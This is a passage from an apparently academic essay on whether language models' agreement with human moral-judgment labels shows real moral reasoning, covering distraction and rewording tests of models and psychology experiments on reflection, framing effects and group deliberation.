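The table lists the Bradley-Terry scores of the models that differed significantly from the human answers, which score 0. A score of +0.33 means people would prefer the model's answer about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means about 41%.

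| Task | Ready-made vignettes | Relevant facts buried |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant facts | GPT-4o +0.33, o1 +0.24, DeepSeek V3 +0.17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.14 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21, DeepSeek V3 −0.14 |
| Weigh them | GPT-4o +0.28, o1 +0.25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.18 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.34, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.17 |
| Explain why they matter | GPT-4o +0.18 | None |
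| Reach a conclusion | Llama 3.3 +0.20 | None |
| Say what else to find out | DeepSeek V3 +0.22, Llama 3.3 +0.20, GPT-4o +0.17, Gemini 1.5 Flash +0.16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash ahead |

Kilov and colleagues compared six models with people. On vignettes where the relevant facts were already picked out, no model did significantly worse than people at any task. When the relevant facts were mixed in with other details, three of the six models did worse than people at identifying them. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models' moral reasoning because the test's author has already decided which facts matter.

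The human baseline was demanding because it took the best of several people's answers, while only each model's first answer counted. A model that fell short of it may still have done better than a typical person. The two experiments differed in more than the buried facts. The second set of cases was new to the models, and most of its judges lived in Britain, while most of the first group lived in the United States or Canada, so we can't say how much of the reversal came from the irrelevant detail.

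The philosophers' answers did no better than the general public's on any task. Philosophical training may not help with everyday dilemmas, or the judges, who were also members of the public, may not have recognised a better analysis. The experiment was designed to get beyond verdicts, but it still measured which answers most people in a pool preferred.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) later ran a better-controlled comparison in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They gave eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same 1,000 cases with and without distractions. GPT-5.4 had written the cases. The distractions were irrelevant details, unrelated emotional stories, or earlier chats about something else. Each model listed the morally relevant features of every version, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were in meaning. The models'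 average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Distractions often changed the number of features a model listed, but apparently not their content. The measure can detect failure, since a much smaller and older model sometimes scored no higher than it would have on unrelated cases.

This is good evidence that newer models are harder to distract than the earlier results suggested, but an average can hide one important omission. If five of the six features a model lists have close matches at 0.90 and the sixth, which could be the landlord's promise, has only a loose match at 0.60, the average is still 0.85. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues also point out that a model could pass by giving the same generic list every time. They didn't score the lists for correctness, and relied on earlier studies for the claim that models do well on cases without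 distractions.

### What these tests add to accuracy

Held-out items are usually worded like the training items, so a good score can depend on the wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". To average out such effects, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used three equivalent forms of each question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions, for 60 answers per scenario from each of 22 models. A model whose verdict changes with the option labels has no settled view of the case, so its agreement with a rater on one wording is partly luck.

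People's answers also depend on wording, as the delivery-van experiments showed. A model that perfectly predicted the pool's average answer would change its answers with the wording in the same way, so it would fail a rewording test because it was accurate about the raters. Failure is therefore evidence that a model doesn't give reflective conclusions, but not necessarily that it fails to predict the pool.

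The same is true of buried facts. If most raters overlook a sentence in a long description, a model that predicts their labels should ignore it too. A model that uses the sentence correctly has learned something that training on those labels doesn't reward. But the test covers only facts in the text, and the landlord's promise was in a newspaper. Kilov and colleagues' last task, which is to say what else to find out, comes closer to addressing this problem. A model that asked whether the landlord had agreed to wait would be partway to the answer all ten raters would give if they knew about the promise.

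A model's stated reasons let us make testable predictions about its verdicts in other cases. Two models may both call the eviction wrong, one citing the promise and the other the hardship of losing a home. We would then expect their verdicts to differ if the landlord had made no promise, or if the tenant had somewhere else to live. We couldn't predict this from their accuracy on the original item alone.

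The designers of these tests must decide which facts are relevant. Everyone agrees that the day of the week is irrelevant, but people may disagree about whether it matters that the tenant is the landlord's cousin. In the study of newer models, two experts checked 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. The experts could still share a mistaken view of relevance, and models that made the same mistake would then score higher.

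### Whose conclusion a competent model gives

Suppose two models pass all of these tests. When we put the news report about the landlord's promise in the middle of a long description, both find it and cite it as a reason against the eviction, and both keep their verdicts when we reword the question. One gives a probability of 0.9 that the eviction is wrong. The other gives 0.2 because it puts more weight on the landlord's need for the rent. In the version of the example where people still disagree after reading the report, six raters reach the first conclusion on reflection, and Alice and three others reach the second. Both models respond to relevant considerations and differ only in how much weight they give them, so a tester who marked one down would be taking sides in the raters' disagreement.

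Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the problem of pluralism. According to UAB Reporter, they suggest that the world may eventually need a joint effort to develop separate tests for different cultures. That would make it clearer whose standards a test applies, but people within one culture also disagree. Snoswell and colleagues would assess whether answers are reasonable and consistent instead of comparing them with a supposed ground truth. Two incompatible verdicts can both be reasonable, so passing would no longer identify one correct answer.

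A model can give different answers depending on whose judgment the question seems to request. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports how six models answered when someone sees a crime and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. In one case, the witness sees their best friend breaking into a house. OpenAI's o3-mini said it is right to report the friend and wrote mostly about fairness, but when asked whether people report it, the model said no and wrote mostly about loyalty. Across cases, every model's median rate of "yes" was above 90% when the question was about what is right, and much lower when it was about what people do. The answers to "Do you report it?" were closer to what the models had called right.

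So these models can distinguish what is right from what people do. But "Is it right?" can be answered by different people's standards, so the answer could reflect the majority view of a rater pool, a rule the developers chose, or someone's considered view.

The frontier models in Machidon and colleagues' study predicted the majority label about as well as another rater would. The results don't show how well the models predict individual verdicts. Each of the five raters judged about 300 items on average, enough to compare a model with each person separately, but the published scores use only the majority label, and the study reports no repeated judgments. As with Delphi, scores against majority labels also don't show how well the models predict the pool average. The differences in stated reasons are grounds for caution about inferring reflective agreement from the verdicts, although nobody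 asked the raters whether they would keep their own reasons after thinking again.

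## What happens when people are asked to reflect

Psychologists have run experiments in which they asked people to think again, which Machidon and colleagues didn't ask of their raters. These experiments test an assumption behind every deliberated label, that more thought brings an answer closer to the reflective conclusion.

Nobody can measure that distance directly, but we can check something it implies. Suppose two similar groups judge the same item, and their situations differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the questions. Let $a_1(x,t)$ and $a_2(x,t)$ be their average answers after time $t$. If both groups are approaching one reflective conclusion, the gap

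$$g(x,t)=|a_1(x,t)-a_2(x,t)|$$

should shrink towards zero as $t$ grows. While the gap is $g$, at least one group's average must be $g/2$ or more away from the conclusion. A shrinking gap is weaker evidence, because both groups could be settling on the same mistake.

### Philosophers told to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran this kind of test on people who reflect for a living. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, nearly all of them American. Each person judged two of three versions of the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people and someone can save them by killing one other person. In "Switch", the rescuer diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In "Push", the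 rescuer shoves a hiker into its path, and in "Drop", the rescuer pulls a lever that drops someone in front of it.

Everyone judged Switch and one of the other two, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| People who gave Push and Switch the same rating | 24% | 45% |
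| People who gave Drop and Switch the same rating | 46% | 70% |

People who had just judged Push or Drop rated Switch more harshly. Order also changed the ratings of Push and Drop, but only by 0.3 and 0.5 points.

The researchers asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the control group, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49. Reflection changed the average ratings, and 39% of the reflection group gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the control group. But it didn't detectably reduce the effect of the order of the cases, although the study had a 95% chance of detecting a fairly small reduction.

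Expertise didn't reduce the effect of order either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they were more resistant to the effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no more resistant than the others.

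A second test changed only the wording. Participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident. In the disease case, one programme would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the outcomes were worded as people saved, and 79% did when the same outcomes were worded as deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

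These percentages come from the first case each person saw, and the wording was randomly assigned. Apart from sampling error, the 47-point difference means that at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently with the other wording. The majority label also changes from the certain option to the gamble. A model could match every majority label collected with one wording and still get the philosophers' majority label wrong with the other.

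The philosophers may have been responding to a real difference between the wordings. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this should have affected the second case each person saw just as much as the first. But answers to the second case moved towards those given to the opposite wording, as if the first case had anchored them. They accept that some other rational explanation is possible, and say their results surprised them.

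The reflection also lasted only a minute and a half, far less than the five days Evans imagined for Alice, so the experiment doesn't rule out that much longer reflection would close the gap. However, many of the philosophers had been thinking about these cases for years, and 77% were already familiar with the trolley problem and the principle philosophers most often use to explain it.

That principle, the *doctrine of double effect*, holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In an earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases also affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine (62% in one order and 46% in the other). Such an effect would be a serious problem for reflective equilibrium, because a thinker who adjusts her principles to fit her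 judgments could turn an accident of order into a principle, then use it to decide other cases. The 2015 study didn't find this effect (59% and 62% endorsed the doctrine). But it did find that philosophers' views on whether harming someone face to face is better or worse depended on whether they had just read Push or Drop. The evidence about principles is therefore much less consistent than the evidence about cases.

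### Good arguments and time to weigh them

Reflection should also help people tell good arguments from bad ones. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), using a story about consensual incest between adult siblings. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and some had extra time to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only when they had the extra time.

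If this result holds, it is good news for deliberated labels, because time made people more responsive to the quality of reasons. But the result is suggestive at most, because the sample was small. Sykora, in *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, reports 142 people from a Harvard study pool, or about 35 for each combination of argument and time.

Paxton and colleagues' other main finding has not held up well. They gave some people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short maths problems with tempting wrong answers, before a series of moral dilemmas. These people gave more *utilitarian* answers, accepting harm to one person for a greater overall benefit. FORRT's catalogue entry on the paper, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two failed replications. In the one it describes, people who took the test first didn't give more utilitarian answers.

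*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), a later study, used a different prompt and found a different kind of change. It reports that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This fits the trolley results, where people told to reflect distinguished more sharply between Switch and the cases that use someone's death as a means. "More reflection" may therefore mean different things in different experiments, and a project that tells raters to "think carefully" may unknowingly push their judgments in a particular direction.

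### Asking the same people again

Each of these experiments took place in one sitting, so they don't show whether a changed answer lasts. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, many answers about policies and economic preferences were stable, but answers to moral dilemmas may be less stable.

The philosophers' results show that even a perfect retest could mislead. Suppose a philosopher chooses the gamble when the question gives the number of deaths, and chooses it again when she reads the same question a month later. She has passed the usual test for an individual verdict. Yet there is a substantial chance she would have chosen the certain option both times if the question had given the number of survivors. Repeating a question with the same wording removes momentary lapses, but it doesn't separate the effect of the wording from the person's view.

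A better retest would change the wording and order between rounds. If people still gave the same answer, we could be more confident that it reflected their own view. To study reflection as well as stability, researchers could give people arguments or missing facts after the first round, varying the order from person to person, and ask again weeks later to see whether their answers had moved closer together.

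### Group discussion of factual questions

On factual questions, researchers can check whether deliberation brings people closer to the truth as well as to each other. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires eight estimation questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

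The average of just four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of the first answers from 1,400 people. To see what this implies, let $s$ be the error that people share and $\sigma^2$ the variance of their individual answers. The expected squared error of an average of $n$ independent answers is

$$s^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With 1,400 people, the second term almost disappears, so nearly all the remaining error is shared. Four group answers are too few to remove much random variation, so they could be more accurate only if discussion had reduced the shared error. Navajas and colleagues used a different measure of error, but when they looked at bias directly, they also found that the groups' answers were less biased than the simple averages of their members' first answers.

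On questions the groups hadn't discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%, so a second chance to answer wasn't enough on its own. The groups' answers were also more accurate than those produced by seven simple formulas for combining the members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their decisions.

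This is the best evidence for deliberated labels, because discussion reduced a kind of error that extra raters can't reduce. Research had a similar effect on the students in Salikutluk and Jäkel's study.

How small groups compare with a large crowd depends on what the crowd gets wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research in which small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the truth, depending on how strong their members' bias was. Simple voting can produce this pattern. On the misleading questions in the 100-question test, a majority vote among three gives the reflective answer 21.6% of the time, but a majority vote among 25 almost never does. The same paper cites a study in which social influence made people more accurate and less polarized, even on questions affected by political bias.

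Discussion in Buenos Aires also made people's answers more alike within each group, but it moved the groups' averages further apart. This does little harm when the question is the height of a tower, because averaging several groups cancels much of the difference. A person's final answer to a moral question, however, might depend on which four strangers she sat with, and no measurement could show which group was right.

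### Discussion of disputed labels

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied discussion in actual labelling work with 316 workers recruited on Mechanical Turk. The fairly objective task was to decide, using an official definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The subjective task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic.

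Workers first labelled items alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups lost a member, leaving two people who disagreed. The groups discussed the item in writing over two rounds. Each worker then privately chose one of the labels or declared the case "irresolvable".

In the objective task, workers labeled 25 sentences with known answers, and their labels became more accurate after discussion. Accuracy didn't detectably improve among workers who only reconsidered their labels, or among those who saw that others disagreed but couldn't discuss it. These two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result agrees with what happened in Buenos Aires.

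Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved if everyone in the group ended with the same label. The workers' own explanations of why people disagreed helped to predict resolution. If everyone in a group said the answer depended on personal taste, the odds of resolution were about one-ninth of the odds if nobody did. Vague definitions and contradictory evidence also made resolution less likely. Workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so the failure to agree may partly have caused them. Someone who has just failed to persuade two others may decide that the question was a matter of taste.

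Surprisingly, disputes about sarcasm were not significantly harder to resolve than those about places. In groups split two to one, there was no significant difference between how often the group adopted the original majority's label and how often it didn't. However, workers had a financial reason to agree, because the researchers offered a bonus when everyone in a group chose the correct answer.

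Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. In resolved disputes with known answers, groups were more likely to be right when members blamed the disagreement on missing context, and less likely when they thought the case needed more expertise. Groups were also less likely to be right when members contributed equally, though one might expect equal participation to help. The sarcastic reviews had no official answers, so the researchers could count how often groups agreed but not how often they were right.

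Chen and Zhang's (2023) labelling procedure separates disputes from gaps in the item itself. Items that cause disagreement go to a discussion that produces new guidelines, and ambiguous items get more context. The landlord example would need more context, because raters who haven't been told about the promise can't learn about it by discussing the eviction.

Moral disputes, like the sarcasm task, have no official answer. *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2024) describes two studies in which 3,288 and 582 people judged whether a controversial action was acceptable, then discussed it in groups of three. The paper notes that discussion sometimes makes people more moderate and sometimes produces no consensus, for reasons that were largely unknown. When a group does agree, its members may have found a better reason, or one of them may have given in to avoid an argument, but a dataset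 would record the same label in both cases.

### One conclusion, many, or none

One view is that each question has a single reflective conclusion, which labels approach slowly. The argument for it is that many moral disagreements depend on facts, and deliberation demonstrably improves people's beliefs about facts. In the landlord example, all ten raters move to 0.9 once they learn about the promise. If most disputes were like this, giving raters more time, information and discussion would bring them closer to a common answer, even if no project ever reached it.

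The philosophers are the main difficulty for this view. They had expertise, knew the cases and were told to reflect, yet their answers depended on the order and wording of the cases as much as other people's did. They may have needed more time, and famous puzzles may be unusually hard. But if years of study aren't enough for these questions, labels that raters produce in minutes or hours could be very far from the reflective conclusion.

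Others would say that each person has her own reflective conclusion. People can agree on every fact and weigh the facts differently, as Alice and the other three did in the version where the news report moved them only to 0.2. This would explain why some disputes persist after a good discussion. It also fits the survey data, in which most of the stable variation was specific to a person and a question. On this view, more deliberation should make each person's answer steadier but won't necessarily bring different people's answers closer.

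This view is hard to reconcile with the 47% of philosophers whose choice depended on whether the question was worded in terms of deaths or survivors. They can't all have been consulting a settled personal view, at least not one that brief reflection could uncover. Even the philosophers who reported stable opinions on the trolley problem were influenced by the order of the cases. Stable survey answers don't resolve this problem, because the survey repeated its questions without asking people to reflect in between.

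The third view is that there is often no reflective conclusion to find, because the result depends on the path a person takes. Suppose Alice reads everything relevant to evictions. If she starts with tenants' accounts of losing their homes, she may come to see the landlord's need for rent as an excuse. If she starts with small landlords who went bankrupt, she may read the tenants' accounts as sad but beside the point. Either way, she ends up with the same information, but she has learned to weigh it differently.

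If Alice's reflective conclusion is supposed to be what makes an answer right for her, she can't choose between the paths by asking which one leads to the right answer. Asking her afterwards wouldn't help either, since she would probably say that whichever path she took had helped her see the issue more clearly. She could follow her present views about how to reflect, but she may be as undecided about those as she is about evictions. Philosophers who support reflective equilibrium or ideal advisers have long known about this problem. Rawls allowed for it, and Sobel pressed it as an objection.

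The experiments support part of this argument. The order in which people see cases changes their judgments and sometimes their principles, and the effect persists when they reflect. Discussion makes the views of separate groups diverge. But the experiments found these differences after only minutes, and the third view requires differences that remain after people have considered everything. Some of the effects might fade within a day.

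The trolley study also provides evidence against a sweeping version of the third view. On average, people judged Push worse than Drop and Drop worse than Switch, whether the cases came first or second. Only 2% of participants thought Switch was worse than the case they compared it with. Order affected the size of the difference people saw between the cases, but almost never reversed it.

The three views may each be right about different items. When a dispute comes from a missing fact, it is reasonable to expect people to reach one conclusion. When informed people disagree and their views stay the same across several wordings and orders, each person may have their own conclusion. When someone's answer keeps changing with irrelevant details, the best explanation may be that they have no conclusion yet and could reach more than one. The evidence doesn't show how many moral questions fall into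 each group, but it does count against assuming that they all fall into the first.

### A model's answer when the path matters

To apply the third view to models, write $r(x,u,p)$ for the conclusion that person $u$ reaches on item $x$ by path $p$. If every reasonable path gives the same value, we can drop $p$ and speak of her reflective conclusion as before. Otherwise, let $D$ be the distance between the highest and lowest values. Any single prediction $f$ must then satisfy

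$$\max_p |f-r(x,u,p)|\ge \frac{D}{2}.$$

If Alice would end at 0.8 by one path and 0.2 by the other, $D$ is 0.6, and every prediction is at least 0.3 away from one of her conclusions, however good the model or the labels are. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which she would not give on either path.

For such items, a model cannot have learned Alice's reflective judgment, because there is no single judgment to learn. A developer could make the claim meaningful by specifying the path of reflection, for example "what Alice would conclude after reading these six arguments in this order and discussing them for an hour". That claim can be tested, at least in principle, but which model counts as correct would depend on the path the developer chose. A model could also report the range of conclusions that Alice might reach, and researchers could compare that range with the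 answers of similar people who had taken different paths.

Ordinary quality control can hide the effect of question order. Projects often give all raters the same guidelines, examples and question order to make the labels more consistent. If the order affects everyone in the same way, raters will agree more, the noise ceiling will rise, and a model will be able to score higher. The developer may take this as a sign that the questions have clear reflective answers, when the raters agree partly because they all saw the same material in the same order. Randomising the order and wording would lower the score and make the labels more informative.

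None of these experiments scored a model, so they can only help show what a model's agreement with deliberated labels could mean. On factual questions, labels from people who have discussed the answer predict the reflective conclusion better than quick individual labels do, and researchers can measure how much better. On moral questions, agreement with deliberated labels supports a claim about the raters' majority or average answer, for one wording and one order of presentation. A claim about individual verdicts would also require people to give the same answer when the wording changes. A claim about reflective conclusions makes sense only for items on which different reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same answer, and these experiments were too short to identify those items.
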